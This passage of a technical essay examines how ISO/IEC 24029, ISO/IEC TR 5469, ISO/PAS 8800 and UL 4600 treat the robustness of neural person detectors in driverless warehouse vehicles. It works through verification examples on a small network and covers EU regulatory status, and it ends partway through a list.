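# Robustness requirements in AI safety standards and the case for certifying neural person detection

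## Neural person detection as a safety function, and the two objections to certifying it

Person detection is the automatic recognition of people in sensor data, usually camera images. Mobile robots, driverless trucks and cars use it to slow down or stop before they hit someone. Factories have long used simpler devices for this, such as light curtains and laser scanners, which react to anything that enters a set zone. A camera with a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from example data) can distinguish a person from a pallet and detect someone leaning into the vehicle's path above the height of a laser beam. But its reliability is much harder to establish, because nobody wrote down the rule it uses to detect people.

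Four publications now describe the evidence that developers of such systems should gather. ISO/IEC 24029, a three-part series, covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning their ability to maintain performance when inputs or conditions vary. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions generally, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products. ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, and UL Standards & Engagement is an American one. It is an open question whether a detector with all this evidence should be trusted to protect people from moving machines, and there are two main objections.

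### A stop that depends on a camera

A driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse. Its cameras feed a neural network, and when the network detects a person within stopping distance, a controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unaltered reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469, contains a worked example of a similar machine. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a human-driven forklift with an AI system that should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise a person, and the brake never engages. Afterwards, nobody has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

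The stop is a safety function, meaning that it achieves or keeps a safe state when a particular hazard arises. Here the hazard is the vehicle striking someone, and the safe state is standstill. The function covers the whole chain from lens to brake, so even a perfect brake doesn't help if the network fails to detect the person. Functional safety, the engineering discipline concerned with such functions, treats them as the second of three ways to reduce risk. Designers should first make the machine inherently safer, for instance by making it slower or lighter, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn users.

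IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, defines four levels of required reliability for safety functions, called safety integrity levels. Each sets a target rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to act when needed. For a function in frequent or continuous use, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and each further level lowers the limit by a factor of ten. Level 2 therefore allows fewer than one in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. Higher levels also require stricter methods of specification, design and review, because engineers can't calculate a failure rate for programming mistakes as they can for a relay.

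The whole field distinguishes between failures like the relay's and failures like the program's. A random hardware failure happens when a part fails, such as when a contact welds shut or a memory cell flips. Nobody can say when it will happen, but data from large numbers of parts shows how often it does, and designers respond with duplicate channels and self-tests. A systematic failure, as ISO/IEC TR 5469 defines it, follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. For example, if a programmer enters a distance in the wrong unit, every copy of the product will contain the error, and adding a second channel that runs the same code won't protect against it.

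Suppose the warehouse vehicle approaches a worker crouching behind the corner of a rack. The camera works, the processor computes correctly, and the code matches its design, but the network gives the crouching figure a score just below the threshold for a stop. No part has broken, so this is not a random hardware failure. It does fit the literal definition of a systematic failure, since the same image will produce the same miss every time and retraining might fix it.

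The established defences against systematic failure assume a specification, and a learned detector has none in the usual sense. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes several resulting difficulties. The choice of training data replaces a written specification, so there is no separate statement such as "detect crouching people" that a reviewer could trace through to the finished product. Engineers who add images to deal with one hazard may change how the network behaves towards another. Testers of ordinary software can match their tests to the structure of the program, but the structure of most learned models does not clearly correspond to the structure of the problem.

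In use, a detector's misses will look random, because they depend on who is crouching, where, and in what light. But a relay's failure rate depends more or less on the relay alone, while a detector's miss rate also depends on the scenes it encounters and changes when they do.

Engineers in the car industry call this kind of shortcoming a functional insufficiency, meaning a limit in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. The term comes from ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard that ISO/IEC TR 5469 cites on performance limits. *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) likewise lists "output insufficiencies" of AI elements separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. This separate category obliges developers to look for ways a system could cause harm even when it works exactly as built.

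### The two objections

Testers can measure misses by showing the detector many encounters with people, recording the share *p* in which it fails to respond in time, and comparing *p* with a target. The targets are strict. If the vehicle has to stop for someone ten times an hour and each missed encounter counts as a dangerous failure, level 2 allows about one miss in ten million encounters. Running enough tests to support such a figure is a separate problem, and the two objections would remain even if it were solved.

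The adversarial objection is that someone can build an input in which the detector misses a person. The miss rate *p*, measured on ordinary data, applies only when scenes occur about as often as they did in the tests. If someone selects or makes a scene because it causes a miss, *p* does not bound the risk, however low it is and however accurately it was measured.

Such inputs can be physical objects. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to make a detector miss or misclassify objects, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 refers to work in which stickers on objects badly distorted a model's output. It adds that good practice for conventional software is not sufficient against such inputs. It also mentions that sensor noise or a hardware fault may shift the output noticeably, although the perturbations that attackers use are typically far from random. The objection therefore has some force even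 on a site with no attackers, but it is weaker there because testers can study how often accidental noise occurs.

How strongly this objection applies to the warehouse vehicle depends on people as well as networks, because someone has to make the pattern, bring it into the building and get it in front of the camera. A manufacturer could reply that this will hardly ever happen. That may well be true, but it rests on a judgement about motive and access, which no number of ordinary test images can support.

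The distribution-shift objection applies even without an attacker. Test results hold only for conditions like those tested, and the conditions of use will differ. Let *e* be the share of encounters in use that fall outside the tested conditions, *q* the miss rate in those encounters, and *p* the miss rate in the rest. The overall miss rate is then (1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*. Testing provides an estimate of *p* but not of *e* or *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in ten million, *e* is one in a thousand, and *q* is one in a hundred. The overall miss rate is then about one in 100,000, a hundred times the rate measured in testing, and nearly all the misses occur in untested conditions.

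The shift can have ordinary causes, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists seasonal change, different lighting and the replacement of a sensor with a new variant. It can also occur without any new kind of input. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), the draft of the third part of ISO/IEC 24029, separates robustness inside the intended domain (the set of inputs the network may receive) from robustness to out-of-distribution inputs. It counts familiar data arriving in different proportions as out-of-distribution. Its example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women that then serves a group in which 80% are men. The same kind of shift would occur if a detector tested mostly on people walking upright were used in an aisle where staff spend the day bending down to low shelves.

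The two objections need different answers. A manufacturer can limit distribution shift by declaring a narrow operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system should work, such as lighting, site and speed, and by keeping the vehicle within it. This does little against an adversarial patch, because a worker with the patch printed on their shirt, standing in good light in the middle of an aisle, is inside any operational design domain that would be practical for a warehouse. Conversely, a proof that no small change to a given image can hide the person in it does not show that the detector will work on images unlike that one.

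### What kind of documents these are

The letters in an ISO document's number show how much authority it has. According to ISO, an International Standard provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. A Technical Report (TR) contains information but no requirements. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is published quickly to meet an urgent market need and can last at most six years, after which ISO converts it into an International Standard or withdraws it.

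Certification needs requirements that an auditor can check. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a note warning buyers about certificates for a different guidance standard, explains that ISO policy allows conformity assessment only where a standard contains specific provisions written "in a clear and auditable way". According to the note, certificates against guidance have no value. ISO also doesn't issue certificates itself and leaves certification to outside bodies.

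By that test, nobody can be certified to ISO/IEC TR 5469 or to the first part of the robustness series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), which is also a technical report. The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a full International Standard, but it covers methods for proving robustness properties. A certificate could show that an assessor had applied formal methods properly, but not whether the detector was good enough for a warehouse. The draft third part works similarly for statistical methods. Under its December 2025 text, developers must choose their own robustness thresholds and justify them.

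ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause headed "Requirements for conformity", so an outside body can assess a developer against it, but it covers series-production road vehicles, which excludes warehouse trucks. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the American national standard UL 4600, comes closer because it covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It would fit the driverless pallet carrier better than the forklift with a driver. As UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains, the standard takes a "safety case" approach, in which developers must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An assessor judges that argument against the standard, which sets no fixed miss rate that every detector must beat.

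Two of these texts may soon be supplemented or replaced. ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 on 28 April 2026. A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the same subject as ISO/IEC TR 5469. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part of the series as a set of requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. If that part is published in this form, developers will have auditable requirements instead of advice. The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

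In the table, "requirements" means provisions that a developer must meet to claim conformity. Using any of the documents is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

| Document | Year | Field | Binding or guidance | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, robustness of neural networks: overview | 2021 | Neural networks in general | Guidance | Published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, the same: formal methods | 2023 | Neural networks in general | Requirements on method | Published |
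| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, the same: statistical methods | None yet | Neural networks in general | Draft requirements on method | Draft; vote closed April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI systems | 2024 | Safety functions in any industry | Guidance | Published; related TS 22440 series in preparation |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles: safety and AI | 2024 | Series-production road vehicles | Requirements | Published; due for revision |
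| UL 4600, evaluation of autonomous products, third edition | 2023 | Vehicles and products without human supervision | Requirements | Published |

### Legal weight in the European Union

European product law usually gives standards their force through a presumption of conformity. If a product follows a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the Official Journal, it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer who follows some other document has to show that the product meets those requirements without the help of that presumption.

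Two laws matter for the warehouse vehicle, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, describes it in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) as covering software, autonomous systems and AI, and gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This explicitly includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err, so on paper the Act directly addresses the adversarial objection.

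But Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the section of the Act's Annex I that already covered road vehicles. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to that section, and Article 15 is not one of them. The Commission must instead add to the Machinery Regulation, by delegated act, health and safety requirements that reflect the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 15. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start to apply to products still fully under the Act. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification, the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027.

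None of the four documents gives a presumption of conformity under either law. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus lets manufacturers rely in the meantime on harmonised standards under the AI Act, but its recitals cite delays to those standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. European adoption alone does not give a document this presumption. For example, the 2023 European version of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is still a technical report.

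Ståhl and Romani call the period up to August 2028 a limbo for workers and argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. EUROGIP is less alarmed, noting that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full even without harmonised standards. Both points are correct but incomplete. Manufacturers must still build safe machines, but the law does not yet specify in detail what evidence of safety is enough for a neural person detector. A manufacturer can include test results and proofs gathered under any of the four documents in the technical file, but will have to persuade whoever reads it that they are sufficient.

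## What ISO/IEC 24029 asks: domains, stability and three kinds of method

ISO/IEC 24029 gives developers methods for collecting evidence about a neural network's robustness. It covers every kind of neural network, including those in products as different as speech recognisers and driverless pallet carriers. Part 1 is an overview, Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and Part 3 covers statistical testing. According to Numalis, a verification-software company, its chief executive Arnault Ioualalen edits the whole series. An ISO editor works towards international agreement and can't dictate the text, but Numalis has a commercial interest in formal methods.

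### Three kinds of method

Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 divides assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Statistical methods measure performance on a chosen dataset and then on data representing changed conditions. Testers of the warehouse detector could count the people it misses in 10,000 ordinary images, add haze to the same images, count again, and check whether the miss rate has risen by more than an agreed amount. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region, including untested ones. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. An example would be a month's trial in a working warehouse, with staff noting every stop that seemed late.

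Statistical and empirical methods differ in repeatability. Two laboratories that run the same network on the same dataset should get the same miss rate, whereas two groups of warehouse staff may disagree about which stops were late. ISO/IEC says the two methods usually need to be combined, and acknowledges that no method yet assesses robustness as a whole. Testers are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything about performance, and proofs usually need approximations because images and networks contain so many numbers.

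Part 1 also sets out a six-step workflow. Developers state their robustness goals and choose metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the network has met the goals. If it hasn't, they return to whichever step fell short. Stating the goals is the hard part. ISO/IEC rejects "robust to inputs dissimilar to the training data" as too vague, because a network could meet that goal fully or not at all depending on the inputs chosen. The improved version specifies that the inputs come from the same domain, that they can be physically realisable or hypothetical, and that testers will choose from a list of metrics. This is clearer, but it still sets no numerical threshold for passing.

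### Domains and their attributes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the published Part 2, describes a domain of possible inputs by attributes of the environment. In its face capture example, the attributes include a face of at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face visible, and a limited vertical camera angle. For the warehouse detector, the attributes might be the distance to the person, the light level, the person's posture, and how much of the body is visible past the end of a rack.

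In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a developer can claim conformity without following a recommendation. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires that clearly defined attributes determine the domain. It only recommends that the description be sufficient for the task, that the attributes have bounds, and that the training data represent the data expected in use. The requirement was softer in the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), where a domain "needs to be" determined by clear attributes if it is "to be of practical use". Both versions only recommend representative training data, which matters for the distribution-shift objection.

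Part 2 calls a domain bounded if it contains a finite number of objects, but a finite set can be far too large to check item by item. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^921,600 values, a number with more than two million digits. Almost all of these images would look like static. The developer cares about the tiny share that a camera in a warehouse could produce, and no formula identifies them. A reviewer can understand "a person crouching behind a rack", but that description doesn't translate into limits on pixel values.

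ISO/IEC distinguishes global robustness properties, which hold for all possible inputs, from local ones, which hold around one sample input. In a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each input has a meaning, such as a distance or a speed, so engineers can write down the range of valid values and prove properties that hold for all of them. A single pixel has no such meaning, so proofs about image networks are mostly local. As ISO/IEC acknowledges, a guarantee for one test image does not extend to another.

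### Four properties

**Stability** is the property closest to the everyday idea of robustness. A network is stable around an input *x* if its decision stays the same for every input near *x*:

for all *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε, decision(*x′*) = decision(*x*)

The expression ‖*x′* − *x*‖ is the distance between the original input and the changed one, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. A common choice of distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 then lets each pixel independently become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. That covers a good deal of sensor noise and faint haze, but not a person turning sideways, which changes some pixels much more. Developers can define the region in other ways. One example in Part 2 is the set of all versions of a car image rotated by up to 5 degrees.

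The question can be closed or open. A closed question is whether the decision holds throughout the region for a given ε. An open question is how large the region can become before the decision changes. The answer is the maximum safe radius, the largest ε for which the stability property holds at that input.

A stable detector can still be wrong. A detector that never reports a person is stable, and a proof of stability around an image of a missed worker shows only that the detector also misses the worker in the nearby images the proof covers. In Part 1, ISO/IEC likewise notes that a stable system may not be robust, although it regards stability as a strong indicator of robustness. A stability proof is therefore useful for safety only if someone has supplied the correct answer for the starting image.

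**Sensitivity** is how much the output changes when the input changes, and it suits networks that estimate a quantity. For example, a developer might require that a 5% change in brightness never shift a network's estimate of the distance to a person by more than 20 cm. According to a note under the standard's definition, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative. Readers can ignore this note because it contradicts the definition. The note in the 2022 draft stated the relationship correctly.

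**Relevance** concerns which inputs influence the output most. Part 2 suggests checking whether a network that recognises vehicles relies on the pixels that show the wheels. If all staff at a test site wear orange vests, a person detector could learn to detect orange instead of people and still pass every test there. A relevance check might reveal this before the detector misses a visitor in a grey coat. But experts may disagree about whether a ranking of pixels by influence is acceptable, and ISO/IEC suggests settling such disputes by a method agreed beforehand, such as a vote.

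**Reachability** covers a network that operates in a loop with its environment, so that each output affects the next input. A developer specifies states that the system must avoid, such as a collision, or must reach. The analysis requires a model of how each action changes the environment. It determines whether the system can reach the specified states or, if chance plays a part, the probability that it will. Reachability comes closest to what a safety function has to achieve, because people are hurt when a vehicle fails to stop, which a single misclassified image may not cause.

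The table separates the requirements from the recommendations in clause 5 of Part 2, which defines the domain and the four properties.

| Subject | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should" or "recommended") |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Clearly defined attributes determine it | Description sufficient for the task; bounded attributes; training data representative of data in use |
| Stability | Express a stability property to prove performance under noise; define the input space, the output space and the expected property | Use it where expected behaviour is regular; use it for any network that makes decisions |
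| Sensitivity | Define the domain and the thresholds to check | None |
| Relevance | None, except in comparisons | Use it where a human could do the task; present the domain and the expected results, or a method for judging them |
| Reachability | The system avoids the specified failure states or reaches the specified goal states | Satisfy the criterion for a given set of starting states |
| Comparing networks on stability, sensitivity or relevance | Same task, same domain, same objective | For relevance, include a method for resolving conflicting results |

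### How the proofs work

Part 2 describes formal verification in three steps. Engineers write a mathematical model of the network, state the requirement in the same mathematical terms, and run a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A trained network suits the first step well because it is already a mathematical function, even if nobody can explain its parameter values.

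A network small enough to check by hand shows how the three outcomes arise. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two internal units:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

score = h1 − h2

The network outputs "person" if the score is at least 0.1. For the input (0.8, 0.3), h1 is 0.5, h2 is 0.1 and the score is 0.4, so the output is "person". The maximum with zero, called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), makes the network piecewise linear, meaning it follows one straight-line formula in each of several regions. According to ISO/IEC, most neural networks in 2023 were of this type.

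**Abstract interpretation** passes whole sets of inputs through the network instead of individual inputs. Urban's lecture course *Abstract Interpretation* (2025) distinguishes the exact mathematical model of a program's behaviour from the abstract version that an algorithm can decide. The simplest abstract version keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number. With ε = 0.1, x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4, so h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h2 between 0 and 0.3. The lower limit on the score is then 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.0. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the method can't confirm the decision. It hasn't found an input that changes the decision either, so the result is inconclusive.

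The limit of 0.0 is too pessimistic because it combines an h1 of 0.3, which requires x1 to be 0.7, with an h2 of 0.3, which requires x1 to be 0.9. The interval method does not account for both units receiving the same x1. More careful methods keep track of such connections. Part 2 mentions two, Fast-Lin and CROWN, that bound each unit with straight lines instead of fixed limits. In the example, h2 never rises above the line 0.75 × (x1 + x2 − 0.9), and substituting this line into the score gives a lower limit of 0.15, which is enough for a proof.

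**Solvers** search for a counterexample and treat the failure of an exhaustive search as proof. The question for the solver is whether any input within ε of (0.8, 0.3) has a score below 0.1. At ε = 0.1, x1 is always larger than x2, so h1 is simply x1 − x2. The other unit has two cases:

- If x1 + x2 is at least 1, the score is (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 1 − 2·x2. It is lowest at x2 = 0.4, where it equals 0.2.
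- If x1 + x2 is below 1, h2 is zero and the score is x1 − x2. Because x1 is at least 0.7, x2 must be below 0.3, so the score is above 0.4.

The exact minimum is therefore 0.2, which proves the decision stable. At ε = 0.2, x2 can rise to 0.5. The input (0.8, 0.5) makes both units 0.3 and the score 0, so the network no longer reports a person. An engineer can inspect this counterexample. The boundary between the two results is where 1 − 2 × (0.3 + ε) equals 0.1, so the maximum safe radius is 0.15.

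| ε | Lower limit from intervals | Lower limit from straight lines | Exact lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 (proved) | 0.3 (proved) | 0.3 (proved) |
| 0.10 | 0.0 (inconclusive) | 0.15 (proved) | 0.2 (proved) |
| 0.15 | −0.2 (inconclusive) | 0.0 (inconclusive) | 0.1 (proved) |
| 0.20 | −0.4 (inconclusive) | −0.15 (inconclusive) | 0.0 (counterexample) |

Solvers handle the cases in different ways. Mixed-integer linear programming gives each unsettled unit a 0-or-1 variable for which side of zero it is on, and leaves the rest as linear constraints. Satisfiability modulo theories combines true-or-false logic with arithmetic. Binarized networks, whose activations are all binary, can be written as a single logical formula. The example needed only one case distinction, but each further unsettled unit can double the number of cases, so such proofs may not scale to a full person detector.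 ISO/IEC concedes that formal methods "can have issues in terms of scalability" but maintains that they apply to all types of neural network.

The exact analysis also gives the small network's sensitivity and the relevance of its inputs. Within ε = 0.1 the score stays between 0.2 and 0.6, at most 0.2 from its starting value. Where x1 + x2 is above 1, as it is at the starting point, the score is 1 − 2·x2, so x1 has no influence. If the developers had expected x1 to be the feature that identifies a person, they would see from a relevance check that something was wrong, even though the stability proof had succeeded.

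**Reachability analysis** repeats this kind of calculation over time. Suppose the warehouse vehicle moves at 2 metres per second, takes ten images a second, needs 1 metre to stop, and starts between 3.1 and 3.5 metres from a standing worker. Each missed image brings it 0.2 metres closer. After ten misses in a row, the gap is between 1.1 and 1.5 metres, and braking still works. After eleven, it is between 0.9 and 1.3 metres, so a collision is possible. The analyst must therefore prove that the network detects the worker in at least one of the first eleven images. The analyst starts with the set of possible gaps, works out which outputs the network can give at those distances, applies the vehicle's response, then repeats the process with the resulting gaps. Working out the outputs is the hardest step because it requires a model of what the camera would record at each distance.

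**Model checking** explores every sequence of steps that a system with a limited number of states can take. Suppose a vehicle brakes only after two detections in a row, and its designers want to know how many misses it can tolerate in five images. A model checker would find that with one miss, two neighbouring images always contain detections, so the vehicle brakes. With two misses, it fails to brake in only one sequence: detected, missed, detected, missed, detected. The method suits this kind of logic around a network better than it suits the network itself.

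ISO/IEC also describes model checking for recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next. Engineers train a simpler "shadow model" with finitely many states to imitate the network, and check the shadow model instead. The result applies to the network only as far as the imitation is accurate. Part 2 defines model checking as "formal expression of a theory", which doesn't help readers who are new to the method. The 2022 draft used these words to define "model", so this is probably an editing mistake.

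### Sampling where proof is out of reach

Statistical methods estimate how often a property fails instead of checking that it holds for every input. In the small network at ε = 0.2, the decision changes in the eighth of the region where x2 is above 0.45, so random testing would quickly find counterexamples. At ε = 0.151, just beyond the maximum safe radius, only about one input in 300 changes the decision. A tester who tried 100 random inputs would find no failure about seven times in ten and might conclude that the network was stable. That conclusion would be nearly right for ordinary noise, but an attacker needs only one input that changes the decision.

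The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), describes five families of statistical method. Testers can measure the drop in performance between normal and abnormal conditions. They can apply a known perturbation to many inputs and count how often the network responds wrongly. They can use techniques from reliability engineering to estimate the probability of failures that rarely appear in ordinary samples. They can also estimate how large a perturbation must be to change a decision, or how sharply curved the network's outputs are. The draft recommends using these last two families only to compare networks, because their results are not reliable as absolute measures.

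For some tests, ISO/IEC describes "minimal pairs", two inputs that differ only in the condition under test. For the warehouse detector, a pair could show the same worker in the same place with the lights on and off. If the dark images also came from a different building, a tester could not tell whether the darkness or the building had caused a higher miss rate.

ISO still lists Part 3 as a draft, at stage 40.60, so its wording may change and developers can't yet claim conformity to it.

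### From design to operation

The final clause of Part 2 applies formal methods to four stages of a network's life. During design, developers identify the features that the network recognises and check separability, meaning how well it keeps different classes apart. During verification and validation, they cover parts of the input domain and measure the impact of perturbations. The small network shows why working in parts can help. Interval bounds were inconclusive for the whole region, but if an engineer splits it at x1 = 0.8, the same method gives a lower limit of 0.1 in each half, which just meets the threshold.

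The deployed network needs a separate check because it may not calculate exactly as it did in the laboratory. Manufacturers often convert a network to lower-precision numbers to make it run faster on a small processor, and even adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. If rounding could lower the example's score by 0.02, the maximum safe radius would fall from 0.15 to 0.14. A proof for the original network would then be wrong for some inputs on the vehicle. Part 2 covers both kinds of change, and the draft of Part 3 recommends statistical tests of their effect.

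For the operation stage, Part 2 covers robustness on the domain where the network is actually used and changes in robustness over time. The draft of Part 3 is more specific about what developers must do, both at this stage and earlier. At the start of a project, they would have to specify and document robustness objectives and metrics. During verification, they would have to cover the domain of use "as much as possible", check each part of it against its own threshold, and test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones. For the warehouse, this could mean testing dim light and a dirty lens together. After deployment, they would have to collect representative data regularly and test the network against the same thresholds, at a frequency that reflects the risk.

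An assessor could check whether these duties were met. If the operator moved the vehicle from a dry-goods hall to a cold store, new data should reveal the drop in performance. But the draft sets no minimum frequency for testing, and by the time the next round of tests reveals a drop, the vehicle will already have been operating with it for some time.

### What the series leaves to its user

The developer still chooses the domain, the perturbations, the size ε and the pass mark, and these choices can decide the result. The small network is stable at ε = 0.1 and unstable at ε = 0.2, and both statements can meet all of Part 2's requirements for expressing a stability criterion. A developer can also choose how many starting images to examine and what share of them must pass. Proving stability for 950 out of 1,000 images may be a good or poor result, depending on whether the other 50 show people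 lying on the floor.

ISO/IEC justifies this openness by the variety of uses. In Part 1, it calls the evaluation of robustness "case-specific", since different organisations and situations need different goals and metrics. In the draft of Part 3, it adds that no list of ways to specify the circumstances a system should withstand can be complete, because these depend largely on the use case. The argument is sound for a series that covers speech, medical images and vehicles. A brightness limit for a camera does not apply to a speech recogniser, and even two warehouses may differ in dust, lighting and clothing.

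The case for a general series is less convincing as a reason for giving so little guidance on how to choose ε. The drafters could have left ε open and still required developers to derive it from measurements, such as how much pixel values vary between images of the same scene on the actual site. Another group could also write a standard for person detection alone, with a fixed list of postures, light levels and perturbations, while the series stays general.

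The draft of Part 3 requires developers to justify their thresholds, fix them before the assessment, and take account of the task, the context and existing good practice. However, if they set no threshold at the start of the project, they may set one during design, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A developer could therefore find that haze raises a detector's miss rate by two percentage points and then set a threshold that allows an increase of three. An assessor could object to the written justification, but the series contains no figure against which to check the threshold.

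## What ISO/IEC TR 5469 asks: classes of AI technology and graded robustness measures

ISO/IEC 24029 starts with a neural network and leaves users of the standard to decide how much robustness is enough. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more likely to link the robustness a network needs to the danger its machine poses, because it starts with the safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the full text of TR 5469.

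Established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it. ISO's January 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery does not cover AI in safety-related sensors, according to its abstract in the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in a machine that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and in the tools engineers use to develop a safety function. A neural network that detects people and triggers a stop falls under the first use.

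### Usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI along two axes. One is the usage level, which describes the AI's role in the safety function. The warehouse examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the document.

| Usage level | Definition | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI runs in the safety-related system, which can act on its decisions automatically | A network detects a person and the vehicle brakes |
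| A2 | AI runs in the safety-related system but can't make automated decisions | A network reports that a camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | AI helps only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool generates the rule that converts speed into stopping distance |
| B2 | AI helps only during development, and the function can't decide automatically | An AI tool helps to develop the dirty-lens warning |
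| C | AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network plans routes around busy aisles, so the vehicle needs to stop less often |
| D | AI is isolated from the safety function and has no effect on it | A network counts pallets on a separate computer |

The warehouse detector is at level A1 because the vehicle brakes on the network's output without anyone approving the decision. The level depends on the machine's design as well as the network. If the manufacturer kept a laser scanner to stop the vehicle and used the same network only to slow it down earlier, the network would be at level C, provided the vehicle was safe enough without the network.

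The scheme also allows a network to be trained only during development at levels A1 to C, while at level D training may continue in operation. A detector that retrained itself every night on the day's images would therefore not fit level A1, even if the retraining improved it.

### Technology classes

The other axis is the technology class, which describes how well existing methods can address the AI's risks. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For example, a simple linear formula with hand-chosen parameters belongs in Class I because a reviewer can check the reason for each parameter. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III technology, no known methods achieve that reduction.

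One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, because engineers can review them like any other code. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes deep learning models as more likely to be Class II or III. A detector may have millions of learned parameters, and a reviewer can't tell from them how it will respond to a crouching worker.

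Whether a detector can be used in a safety function depends on whether it belongs to Class II or Class III. In the classification table of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the entry for Class II is an "appropriate set of requirements" at every level from A1 to C. For Class III, the entry is that no suitable methods were known when the document appeared. The class therefore depends on the state of engineering as well as on the network. If someone invented a reliable way to verify detectors, an existing detector could move from Class III to Class II without any change to its parameters.

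### The three-stage realization principle

Developers of Class II technology have to assemble the appropriate requirements themselves, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers a procedure for this called the three-stage realization principle. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from that data and from people (a stage that includes training), and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers name the properties they want, break each property into topics, find methods that address each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods.

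Egawa and Mariani (2022) traced one such chain in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on the draft. The property is verifiability, and one of its topics is how to assess the network's performance. This requires developers to define what counts as a correct output and which range of inputs they will evaluate. The criteria are performance indicators for pixels, images, image sequences and whole datasets. For the warehouse detector, an image-level indicator might count missed people, and a sequence-level indicator might count approaches in which the network missed a person for so long that the vehicle could no longer stop in time.

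The criteria then have to fit into an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions several established principles for judging this, and they can give different answers. One is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, so a manufacturer could leave out an extra camera if its cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk it removed. Another, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, is that a new system should be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. If the detector replaced a laser scanner, the vehicle would have to be at least as safe as it was with the scanner.

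### Four questions about the data

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes two ways to verify a learned model. Engineers can extract rules from it that people understand, which in theory could make it Class I, or they can judge it indirectly by examining how developers built it. Extracting rules is generally harder, so most of the guidance concerns indirect evidence. It starts from the hazard analysis, in which engineers identify how the machine could hurt someone, and leads to four questions:

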